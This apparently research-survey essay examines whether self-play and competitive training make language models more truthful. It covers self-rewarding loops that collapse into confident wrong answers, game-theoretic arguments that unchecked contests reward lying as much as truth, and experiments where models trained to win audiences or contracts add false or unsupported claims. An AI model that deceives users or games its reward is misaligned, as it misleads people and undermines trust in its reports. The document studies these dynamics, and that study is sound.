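The experimental results are good, though well short of what the theorem guarantees. On one benchmark, self-play lowered the success rate of disguised harmful requests against a 14-billion-parameter model from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, lowered it to 51%. The model still answered 96% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusals. Part of the benefit came from more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks in self-play.

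The improvement also appeared when software other than the classifier used in training judged an automated attack called PAIR, whose success rate fell from 22% to 11%. However, an attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

The reward for safety has little to do with truth. If someone asks a harmless question about chewing gum and the defender falsely replies that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years, the reply earns the full reward because it is neither harmful nor a refusal.

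### Agreement as a reward

A preference model at least learns from people's choices. Some methods do without it and reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers the same question n times, and each answer earns

r(aᵢ) = (number of the n answers that match aᵢ, including itself) / n

Suppose 10 of 16 answers to an arithmetic question are 42, four are 40 and two are 38. The reward for each answer is its share of the 16, so it is 0.625 for 42, 0.25 for 40 and 0.125 for 38, whichever is correct. The average reward is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.47. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every answer is the same.

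This game isn't zero-sum, because the copies of the model are teammates. Each copy's best reply is whatever answer all the others give, whether that is 42 or 40. So for every possible answer, there is an equilibrium in which all the copies give that answer and earn the full reward.

The result of training depends largely on how accurate the model is at the start. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of nine tries is correct 73% of the time, so training the model towards the majority answer is likely to help. At 40%, the majority is correct only 27% of the time, and the same training is likely to make the model consistently wrong. As with a preference model, training tends to turn a slim majority into a unanimous one, but here the votes are the model's own attempts.

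### R-Zero's rise and fall

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a complete training loop on majority votes. Two copies of a model become a challenger, which writes mathematics problems, and a solver. The solver attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If p̂ is the share of attempts that match the label, the challenger earns

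1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble each other. The reward is highest, at 1, when five of the ten attempts agree, and drops to 0.4 when eight agree and to zero when all ten do. So the challenger does best when the solver is evenly split, and the game isn't zero-sum.

The challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and only those on which three to seven of ten attempts match the label go into the solver's training data. The solver earns 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. This filter can keep ambiguous problems as well as difficult ones, because both divide the solver's answers. When only four attempts in ten agree, the label may easily be wrong.

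Huang and colleagues measured average scores on mathematics benchmarks after each round of the loop, which consisted of 15 steps of solver training.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

All three models improved a good deal without seeing any correct answers. Most of the gain came in the first round, and all three scored lower after four rounds than at their peak. The decline began latest in the largest model. Huang and colleagues conclude that a bigger model can delay the decline but not prevent it.

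Wrong labels are a likely cause. *AERO* (2026) describes a similar loop with a 7-billion-parameter model and compares the loop's majority-vote labels with the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. By the fifth and final round, agreement had fallen to 35%. Part of the drop came from the problems getting harder, and DeepSeek-R1 makes mistakes too. Still, a solver that trains on such labels is probably learning wrong answers to most of its problems.

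*RISE* (2026), a paper on a self-training method for models that answer questions about images, suggests that a model can learn something useful even from a wrong label, because attempting the question exercises its reasoning skills. But removing a component that checks the quality of the questions made training unstable in its later stages. The paper concludes that a model can tolerate some wrong labels, but that they do damage as they accumulate.

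A few correct answers from outside also help. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), training began with a small set of easy problems with known answers, and the model's own labels became more accurate from round to round. In a similar set-up, Yu and colleagues found that two models' scores rose for three rounds, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

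### The gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the reward separately from the choice of which tasks enter the training data, whereas most of these experiments change both together. In their main experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter model acts as a proposer, which writes a short Python program with an input, and as a solver, which predicts the output.

The gate is the rule for admitting tasks to the training data. With the gate on, a program enters only if it runs without errors and gives the same output twice in a row. The gate doesn't show the solver the output. With the gate off, every task in a readable format enters.

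The solver is rewarded either for agreement among its 16 answers or for matching the program's real output, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second reward is grounded, meaning it depends on something outside the model. The proposer earns one minus the share of correct answers in eight separate attempts by the solver. A grounded proposer reward counts an answer as correct if it matches the program's real output, while an ungrounded one uses the output the proposer claimed.

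Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an artificial language of 15 operators, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers. Every valid program returns a single whole number. The last two columns give the solver's accuracy on test problems.

| Proposer | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | none | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | real output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
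| Grounded | self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | real output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | real output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | self-agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | self-agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Self-agreement did nearly as well on Python as a reward based on the real output when the gate was on, but the solver's accuracy fell to almost nothing when the gate was off. Within about 200 steps, the solver was agreeing with itself almost perfectly while being almost always wrong, so the difference between its self-agreement reward and its real accuracy was close to 1.

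Bad tasks can do harm because the solver can earn the full reward on them by giving the same answer 16 times, even when the task is a program that doesn't run and so has no correct output. Pu and colleagues found that tasks like these earned more than sound ones. Once every answer is the same, the rewards are all equal too, so the solver stops learning.

The 0.67 isn't evidence that a model can learn from agreement alone, because the gate runs every program and so brings in information from outside the model, although only about the tasks. R-Zero has no such gate. Its filter relies on the solver's own agreement, which may be why R-Zero improved for a while and then declined. When Huang and colleagues removed that filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

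### Why a correct reward wasn't enough

More surprisingly, training on Python also collapsed when the solver's reward used the real output, because some programs had no stable output. For example, a Python program that turns a set of words into a list can put them in a different order each time it runs. The reward compares the solver's answer with the order from one run, so a solver can work through the program correctly and still be marked wrong. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver fails, so without the gate, programs like this filled the training data and the reward became mostly noise.

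This set-up was also the closest to a zero-sum game. When the proposer and the solver are both rewarded based on the real output, their rewards add up to one on average. The collapse happened despite competition and a factually accurate reward, because many of the questions had no single right answer.

A noisy reward is a better explanation for why the model stopped learning than for why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002. The same weights were also learning to write unpredictable programs, which may have damaged the solver, but Pu and colleagues didn't test that.

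In the artificial language, the proposer can't write a program with an unstable output, so the solvers with a grounded reward stayed close to the starting accuracy of 0.53 even without the gate. The solvers with a self-agreement reward still got worse, falling to 0.38 and 0.18. A language without unstable outputs therefore prevents them from ruining a grounded reward. Self-agreement has a separate problem, because a solver can settle on a wrong answer even when every valid question has exactly one right answer. The test set for the artificial language had only 150 problems, so the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance.

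Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". On Python, with the gate off and a self-agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when its proposer was grounded. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The effect may not be general, because in the artificial language the solver with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

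### A slightly leaky gate

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tried filters that let through a fixed share of the programs they should have rejected. These runs used an ungrounded proposer and a self-agreement reward.

| Share of bad programs let through | Accuracy at predicting Python outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The training data showed trouble much sooner. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. With a 40% leak, the model had almost completely lost the ability to predict outputs, yet a broader average of test scores was still slightly above its starting level.

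Opening the gate later didn't help either. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under a strict gate. The same leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a point, so results probably vary a good deal from run to run.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks passed the strict gate into the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the older tasks. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding new tasks from outside instead of loosening the gate.

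## Does the argument for honest equilibria hold when nothing checks the truth?

The argument fails when nothing checks the truth, except for facts that the rules of the game reward players for getting right. When payoffs depend only on what the players say, honesty can be an equilibrium, but so can systematic lying, and both give the players the same payoffs. When payoffs depend on a hidden fact and the players only talk about it, the talk can't change what either side expects to win. The argument does hold in games like Go, where a fact decides who wins, but only for facts about the game itself.

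In Kovařík and Carey's model of debate, each debate ends with an experiment that gives the judge direct information about the world, and the payoffs depend on both the transcript and the experiment's result. Without the experiment, the payoffs can depend only on the transcript.

### When payoffs depend only on words

Suppose two players both know whether some claim is true. A referee who doesn't know, and can't work it out, scores them according to what they say. Let u(t) be the first player's payoff after transcript t, and −u(t) the second player's. The function u depends only on the transcript, not on whether the claim is true. The next two arguments are our own, but they rely only on standard facts about zero-sum games.

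First, each player can ignore what it knows. By von Neumann's theorem, this game has a value v, and the first player has a strategy that averages at least v against any opponent. Because u doesn't depend on the truth, the strategy doesn't have to either, and it works even against an opponent who makes full use of the truth. Similarly, the second player can keep the first player's average to at most v. The value is therefore v whether the claim is true or false, so this referee isn't a truth-tracking judge.

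Second, every honest equilibrium has a matching dishonest one. Suppose both players in an equilibrium swap how they act when the claim is true with how they act when it is false. The same actions earn the same payoffs whether the claim is true or false, so if neither player could gain by deviating before the swap, neither can gain after it. Players who always told the truth about the claim before the swap always lie about it afterwards, and the average payoff is v in both cases.

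An honest equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players are asked how a coin landed, and they know the answer but the referee can never check it. If the referee scores "heads" and "tails" equally, then always telling the truth, always lying and always answering "heads" are all equilibria. If the referee scores "heads" slightly higher, both players do best by answering "heads" however the coin landed. Honest play is an equilibrium only if the referee gives the honest answer the same score whether the coin landed heads or tails.

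The argument doesn't cover claims that a referee can check from the words alone. For example, a referee who can divide can work out that 15 isn't prime. But the argument does cover much of what people ask chatbots. Suppose a preference model learned from people's choices last year that the right answer to "Who is the mayor?" is Smith, and Jones has since won an election. The model still scores "Smith" higher. Its judgments can be right on many questions because the people it learned from knew a lot, but the contest between two answers adds nothing to what they knew.

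### Could the truth simply pay more?

Economists have studied a similar problem called peer prediction, in which people report things nobody can verify and are paid according to how their reports compare with other people's. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proved that no such scheme can always pay more for the truth than for a version with the answers swapped, unless the referee knows something about how common each answer should be.

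To illustrate the proof, suppose 70% of an audience liked a film and everyone reports the opposite of what they thought. The referee receives exactly the reports that an honest audience would have sent if 30% had liked it, so it must give the same rewards. Therefore, if honesty earns a higher reward than swapping when 70% liked the film, swapping earns a higher reward than honesty when 30% did.

Outside knowledge removes the problem, because a referee who already knows that about 70% should have liked the film can tell that the swapped reports are wrong. The original form of peer prediction assumes such knowledge. For questions with two possible answers, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) adjusts this method so that truth-telling earns a higher reward than any other equilibrium.

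A zero-sum game can't use this remedy, because all its equilibria give the same payoffs. In their paper on verification, Kong and Schoenebeck point out that this was true of an earlier scheme, Minimal Truth Serum, which used a zero-sum payment rule. A scheme that gives truthful play a higher payoff has to let the players gain together.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A model earns more if its answer helps a separate model, the expert, to predict what another model answered:

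score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

They prove that if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher, though another can score the same. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, and both answers are equally common. They agree 68% of the time, and by our calculation the average score is about 0.07. If both reverse their answers, neither figure changes. If only one does, its average falls to about −0.21. So a model does worse by switching alone, whether both models were honest or both were reversing their answers.

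Kong and Schoenebeck aren't very worried about swapped equilibria, which they consider unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. That is reassuring for an audience of strangers. It is less so for self-play, where the same weights produce both sides' words and any change of convention reaches both players at once. Something similar happened in the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, where the model that Liao and colleagues trained reversed its lists of items and so did its copy. (Reading this as a swapped convention is our interpretation. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the small number of successful games available for training.)

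Competition between speakers can also produce honesty if the listener can punish them both. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's notes for an MIT course (2024) describes two advisers who know the same fact. The listener believes them when they agree and does something they both hate when they disagree, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. No such punishment exists in a zero-sum contest, because whatever is bad for one adviser is good for the other.

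### Hidden facts and cheap talk

In many games the payoffs depend on a hidden fact, such as which cards a player holds, but nobody checks what the players say about it. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if they don't directly affect the payoffs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do.

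In a zero-sum version, a sender sees a coin hidden under a cup and tells the receiver "heads" or "tails". The receiver then guesses, winning a penny from the sender if right and losing one if wrong. If the sender tells the truth 70% of the time, the receiver can follow the message and win 0.4 pennies per round on average. If the sender lies 70% of the time, the receiver can win the same amount by guessing the opposite. The sender breaks even only by sending messages that carry no information about the coin.

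The same is true of every zero-sum game with cheap talk. Call the game without any talk G, and let its value be v. The proof has two halves:

1. The first player can send the same meaningless message whatever it knows, ignore whatever it hears, and play its best strategy for G. The second player learns nothing from the message and so can do no better than in G. The first player therefore averages at least v.
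2. The second player can do the same, which holds the first player to at most v.

So the game with talk also has value v. Sending meaningless messages is called babbling, and Wolitzky notes that in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as babbling. Liao and colleagues cite the 1982 paper for the same point, that communication is useless between fully rational players in a zero-sum game.

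The theorem concerns payoffs, so it doesn't rule out players telling the truth. A poker player can truthfully remark that it is raining, because the remark can't help the opponent. But the game never rewards a player for being informative about something that matters.

Cheap talk can be very useful when interests coincide. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who has to choose between giving her a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she can tell the truth, but if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, her words convey nothing about her ability.

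There are also cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants the employer to overestimate it by b. She can't credibly state an exact number, since she would always inflate it. But with b = 0.05 she can credibly say whether she is above or below 0.4. If her ability is exactly 0.4, she wants the employer to believe 0.45. The employer will estimate 0.2 if she says "below" and 0.7 if she says "above". Both are 0.25 away from what she wants, so she has no reason to prefer either. In general the cutoff for two messages is ½ − 2b. It reaches zero when b is ¼, and from there on talk conveys nothing.

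The conversations in Deal or No Deal changed roughly as this theory suggests. In the cooperative version, self-play made them longer, and the models often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. When each model cared only about its own items, the conversations became shorter and used fewer distinct words. Liao and colleagues offer another explanation for this change, which is that long arguments tended to break down without a deal and so dropped out of the training data.

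### Bluffing with a jack

Kuhn poker, one of the games that Liu and colleagues used to train language models, is small enough to solve by hand. Kuhn found all its equilibria in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*.

Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a pack containing a jack, a queen and a king. Player one either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one more chip. If player one checks, player two can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding a chip, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins.

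Suppose player one checks and player two holds the jack. The jack loses any comparison of cards, so player two can win only by betting and making player one fold. Player one never folds a king, so a bluff can work only against a queen.

This example uses six hands to find how often player two should bluff. In all six, player one has the queen and checks. Player two has the king in three hands and always bets it, and has the jack in the other three. The last two columns show player one's total win or loss on the hands where player two bets.

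| Player two bets the jack | Hands with a bet | Player one always folds | Player one always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | −3 | −6 |
| One time in three | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Always | 6 | −6 | 0 |

If player two bluffs less than one time in three, player one does best by always folding the queen, but then player two would gain by bluffing every time. If player two bluffs more than one time in three, player one does best by always calling, and then bluffing would only lose player two an extra chip. So in equilibrium player two bets the jack exactly one time in three after a check, which Kuhn proved is part of player two's only equilibrium strategy.

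Player one has a family of equilibrium strategies. In the simplest, it always checks first and then calls a bet with the queen one time in three. This makes player two indifferent as well, here between checking and betting with the jack. In six hands where player two has the jack, player one holds the queen in three and the king in three. If player two checks every time, it loses one chip per hand, or six in total. If it bets every time, it loses two chips to each of the three kings. Against the three queens, it loses two chips on the one call and wins one chip on each of the two folds, which comes to zero. Betting therefore also loses six chips in total.

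The next table shows player one's average result for each deal under these strategies.

| Player one's card | Player two's card | Player one's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the results add up to −1/3, so the value of the game to player one is −1/18 of a chip per hand.

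Player two has this advantage because they can bluff. We calculate from Kuhn's payoff table that the value to player one would be +1/18 instead if player two could never bet the jack after a check and player one knew this.

The right amount of bluffing depends on the stakes. With an ante of a chips and a bet of b chips, the queen is indifferent when player two bluffs with probability b/(2a + b). That is 20% for a bet of half the ante and 43% for a bet of one and a half times the ante. Once the bet is more than twice the ante, player two never bluffs, because a called bluff costs too much. (SPIRAL rewards a model for winning the match, whatever the margin, so its best bluffing rate needn't be one in three.)

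### Is a bluff a lie?

A natural objection is that betting a jack is a move and doesn't assert anything. Both players know the rules allow it, and good poker players can be honest people. A model that learns to bet a jack hasn't learned to say that it holds a king. In SPIRAL, the model can write "I have the jack, so this is a bluff" in its reasoning before it bets.

The objection is right, but it doesn't show that the game favours honesty. Suppose player two can say "I have the king" before betting, and the statement has no direct effect on the payoffs. This is cheap talk, so the value of the game stays at −1/18, and player two gains nothing by saying it only when it is true. If a designer treats bluffs as moves and sets them aside, the game neither rewards nor punishes the assertions that remain.

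A bet works somewhat like a claim to hold a good card, with a chip staked on it, and a call checks the claim. Player one loses a chip by calling when the claim is true, so it doesn't always call, and player two keeps making some false claims. When player one holds the queen, one bet in four is a bluff. If player one could see both cards, it would call every bluff, and player two would stop bluffing. Similarly, honest claims in debate require a judge who can verify facts. They also require an opponent who knows which claims to challenge, which is why obfuscated arguments were such a problem.

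### When the rules make a fact decide

Kovařík and Carey divide a debate into two parts, in which the debaters first choose their answers and then argue. Once the answers are fixed, the argument is a zero-sum game with its own value, so the choice of answers can be treated as a small game whose payoffs are those values.

Apply this to the earlier dispute about a forced win in Go, which the players settle by playing out the position. If they give the same answer, they tie. With best play, the first player's payoffs are:

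| | Opponent answers correctly | Opponent answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 |

The correct answer does better whatever the opponent says, so the only equilibrium is for both players to give it. If a change to the stones changes the correct answer, the best choice changes too. If a referee scored only the players' words, the payoffs for "yes" and "no" would stay the same after that change. Cheap talk doesn't help either, because a remark about the position doesn't commit anyone to playing it.

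The honest-equilibrium argument works for Go because a false claim leads to a losing position under the rules. The rules can penalize false claims only when players can settle them by playing, so the game gives a model no incentive to be truthful about medicine.

The same test applies to other referees. The question is always whether the best answer would change if the fact did.

| Referee | What decides the payoff | What best play tracks |
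|---|---|---|
| Human judge in a debate | The transcript and whatever the judge can verify | The truth, if the judge can settle the last step and the honest side can find the flaw |
| Rules of Go or tic-tac-toe | The final position | Which moves win |
| Rules of Kuhn poker | The cards and the bets | The odds of winning, whatever the players say |
| Rules of a negotiation game | The goods each player ends up with | Profitable trades, whatever the players say about their needs |
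| Rules of Adversarial Taboo | Who says the secret word, and whether a guess is right | The secret word, but no other fact |
| Example answers | Resemblance to the examples | The examples, including their mistakes |
| Preference model | The text of two answers | Whatever beats the other answers in the eyes of raters |
| The model's own agreement | Whether its answers match | Any answer that all the copies give |
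| A program's real output | What the program prints | The behaviour of programs |

Training on example answers and rewarding self-agreement aren't strictly zero-sum games, so the argument about values doesn't apply to them. But their rewards still don't depend on the facts. If swallowed chewing gum really did stay in the stomach for seven years, the same file of examples or the same set of matching answers would earn the same reward.

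### Wouldn't better reasoners be more truthful?

Self-play on games has improved language models' scores in mathematics, and the skill may carry over to finding the truth in general. This is plausible up to a point, since a model that makes fewer reasoning mistakes will say fewer false things by accident.

But a game rewards knowing the truth, and a player can know the truth without telling it. In the coin game, the sender knows how the coin landed and still does best by revealing nothing. In Kuhn poker, player two has to know that its card is a jack to bluff with it at the right rate.

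Mathematics tests can't show whether a model is honest, because it gains nothing from a wrong answer on them. Even a model that would mislead an opponent should try to get the sum right. We would need to test the model on questions where it knows the answer and a falsehood would help it win.

More skilled players can also make the effects of a bad judge worse. When the judge can verify the decisive step, better players find flaws that weaker ones miss, which favors true answers. But if the judge is a preference model that rewards confident answers, skill helps players discover sooner how much it rewards confidence.

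### Would honesty from pretraining survive?

A language model starts self-play having already learned from human text, in which words mostly have their usual meanings, and designers often add a penalty for moving away from that starting point. This is the best of the replies because it addresses which equilibrium training reaches when several give the same reward.

Farrell and Rabin make the same point about people. In their example, Sally could say "my ability is low" whenever it is high, and this would work if the employer understood the code. In a second equilibrium, the employer ignores her. Farrell and Rabin call this second equilibrium absurd when interests coincide, because people who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

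Economists also have a formal version, a 2008 result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that Wolitzky describes. It assumes either that lying carries a tiny penalty, or that senders are occasionally honest and receivers occasionally credulous for no strategic reason. If higher types also send higher messages, either assumption rules out some uninformative equilibria. In standard examples like the one with Sally's ability, only the most informative equilibrium is left.

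The reply succeeds if the referee scores only the words and rewards true and false statements equally. In that case, training neither improves nor damages the model's honesty. Suppose a model tells the truth 90% of the time before self-play. Always lying would earn no more reward than telling the truth, and it would incur a large penalty for moving so far from the model's original behaviour, so the optimum under the penalty is to stay at 90%.

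If the referee favours the falsehood, the outcome depends on the penalty weight, τ. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred the falsehood, a model that started at 90% truthful would end up as follows.

| Weight of the penalty, τ | Share of true answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 6% |

Cheap talk is harder to make honest in a zero-sum game, because there is no informative equilibrium for a small penalty to select. Suppose the sender in the coin-under-the-cup game is fined for each lie. A successful lie turns a loss of one penny into a gain of one, so it is worth two pennies. By our calculation, any fine below two pennies leaves the sender telling the truth exactly half the time and only makes the receiver more trusting. With a fine of one penny, the receiver follows the advice three times in four, and the sender finds truth and lies equally profitable.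 A penalty for drifting from a model that is truthful 90% of the time works in a similar way. Some honesty survives if the penalty is heavy enough, but otherwise the truth rate falls to a half.

There is little evidence from trained models. Liao and colleagues report that researchers often use drift penalties in language games to keep a model's language close to human text. Earlier models in such games had invented codes that people couldn't understand. Honesty requires readable language, but a readable sentence can still be false. The reversed lists in Deal or No Deal came from GPT-3.5, which had learned the ordinary meaning of "the items I want" from a vast amount of text. It lost that meaning within ten rounds of fine-tuning without a drift penalty.

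### What if training never reaches equilibrium?

Real training runs stop early, use limited models and may cycle between strategies, so a theorem about equilibria doesn't predict what a model will do. A model could finish self-play long before any incentive to deceive had much effect on it. This objection is fair, but it weakens the case for debate just as much, because Irving and colleagues can expect honest agents only if training gets close to equilibrium.

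If training doesn't reach an equilibrium, its effect on honesty depends on what each update rewards. When truth makes no difference to the payoff, updates favour neither honesty nor dishonesty on average, though a particular run can still drift either way by chance. When a referee favours a falsehood, updates push the model towards it from the start.

In games with cheap talk, the period before equilibrium may be the worst for honesty. At equilibrium, the receiver no longer responds to messages in any way that affects the payoffs, so lying gains the sender nothing. Early in training, a newly pretrained receiver probably believes most of what it reads. If the receiver in the coin game follows the advice 90% of the time, the sender loses an average of 0.8 pennies per round by telling the truth and wins 0.8 by lying. Reinforcement learning will then make lies more common until the receiver learns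 to distrust the advice.

The people who use the model afterwards haven't been through that training, so they are more like the receiver at the start, who believes what the model says.

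## Does training or competing to win make models less truthful?

Training a model to win can make it less truthful when winning means persuading someone who can't check the facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a model to win over a simulated social media audience, and the share of its posts containing false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the same training made another model's posts more accurate. There is almost no direct evidence about models trained on games without a judge, such as tic-tac-toe and poker, because researchers tested these models' reasoning and not their honesty.

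Some experiments on deception train a model's weights, and a habit learned that way can carry over into other conversations. Others change only the prompt, so they show how a model behaves in a particular situation but not what it has learned from competition.

### A game about lying

SPIRAL's training on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and negotiation made a model much better at Truth and Deception, a game it had never practised. One player knows which of several facts is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then tries to pick the true one. Liu and colleagues tested the model in matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested it on Pig Dice, in which players roll a die for points and lose the turn's points if they roll a one.

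| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins at Truth and Deception | Wins at Pig Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 75.5% | 97.6% |
| SPIRAL, tic-tac-toe only | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| SPIRAL, Kuhn poker only | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| SPIRAL, negotiation only | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| SPIRAL, all three games | 84.0% | 99.8% |

Most of the increase from 49.6% to 84.0% probably has little to do with lying. The instruction-tuned model showed three quarters of that increase without playing any games. Training on tic-tac-toe, where players hide no information and don't talk to each other, produced 30 of the 34 points.

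A good part of the improvement at Truth and Deception is probably just better formatting and rule-following, as the Pig Dice results suggest. The base model won about one match in 500, which is unlikely in a dice game unless most of its moves were invalid. In *TextArena*, which describes the collection of text games that SPIRAL uses, Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend on whether a model understands the rules and the format, as well as on how well it plays. TextArena's *create game* guide for developers lists invalid moves alongside wins and draws among the outcomes that a game's code has to handle.

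The full SPIRAL model still beat the instruction-tuned one by 8.5 points, which could come from better lying, better lie detection, or knowing more facts. Liu and colleagues don't report results by role. If the model played both roles equally often, it could have won 17 more of every 100 games it played as the deceiver and no more as the guesser, or the reverse. Guertler and colleagues don't make the cause any clearer, since they describe the game in a single line and tag it with skills that include bluffing, persuasion and logical reasoning.

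Practice at bluffing doesn't seem to be the main reason models did well at Truth and Deception. When the three models that had each trained on one game played Truth and Deception against each other, the negotiation model won 55.8% of its matches, the tic-tac-toe model 48.7%, and the poker model, which had practiced bluffing, 45.4%.

As in the coin-under-a-cup game, talk would be useless between two perfect players who couldn't recognise the true fact from general knowledge. A win rate of 84% therefore depends on Gemini's weaknesses as well as the model's strengths.

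A tournament that recorded each role separately would be more informative. *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* proposes one based on the party game Two Truths and One Lie, with each model alternating between making up the lie and trying to spot it. But even a clear improvement at lying wouldn't show that a model had become less honest with its users, because the rules of Truth and Deception require one player to mislead.

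### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou's experiment is closer to self-play with a preference model than to SPIRAL. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article, then writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read both versions and choose one. They never see the source, so they can't tell whether a message is accurate.

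Training makes the model more likely to produce the version that the majority chose. In the variant shown in the next table, the model also learns to predict the comments that audience members wrote about the two versions. El and Zou trained two models with 8 billion parameters, each on 1,024 items per task, and tested them on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources to find false or unsupported claims, and human evaluators validated these checks.

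| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns give the share of messages with at least one false or unsupported claim. It rose in five cases out of six, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Several of the increases are tiny, such as those in sales, which amount to about four extra pitches in 1,024 for Qwen and three for Llama. If each test item produced one message, then by our rough calculation only Qwen's increase on social media is clearly too large to be chance, and Llama's decrease there is borderline.

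The paper's abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% is also how far the trained model's share of simulated customers' choices rose above 50%, not an increase in total sales.

The persuasive gains seem to carry over to people. El and Zou showed human participants two product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained one, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), nearly the same rate as the simulated customers.

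The published examples suggest that false claims get in when the trained models add details the source doesn't support. In describing a case for a Garmin watch, the untrained model didn't mention the material, while the trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material". The case may well be silicone, but the product description didn't say so. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model gave no number, and the trained model gave 80.

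In both examples, the trained model added a concrete detail, which makes a message more persuasive, and an audience without the source can't penalise false details. This is our reading of two examples, but it fits the theory of contests decided by words alone, in which training moves the model toward what the referee prefers. However, Llama's posts won more often with fewer false claims, so an audience that can't check anything doesn't always reward made-up claims.

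El and Zou's main results compare the trained models with untrained ones, but not with a model trained on messages picked at random. Some of the change could therefore come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of how that writing was chosen. El and Zou also trained for only one pass over the data, so we don't know whether the false claims would keep increasing if the model went through many rounds against an improving copy of itself.

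### Bidding for a contract

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compete for a client's business while their weights stay fixed. Each of the two bidders has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client sees only what the bidders say. An auditor who can see the profiles counts the false claims. GPT-4o plays both the client and the auditor. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with 96% of the client's choices.

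In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements, and the client's instructions include checking whether each bidder made that promise.

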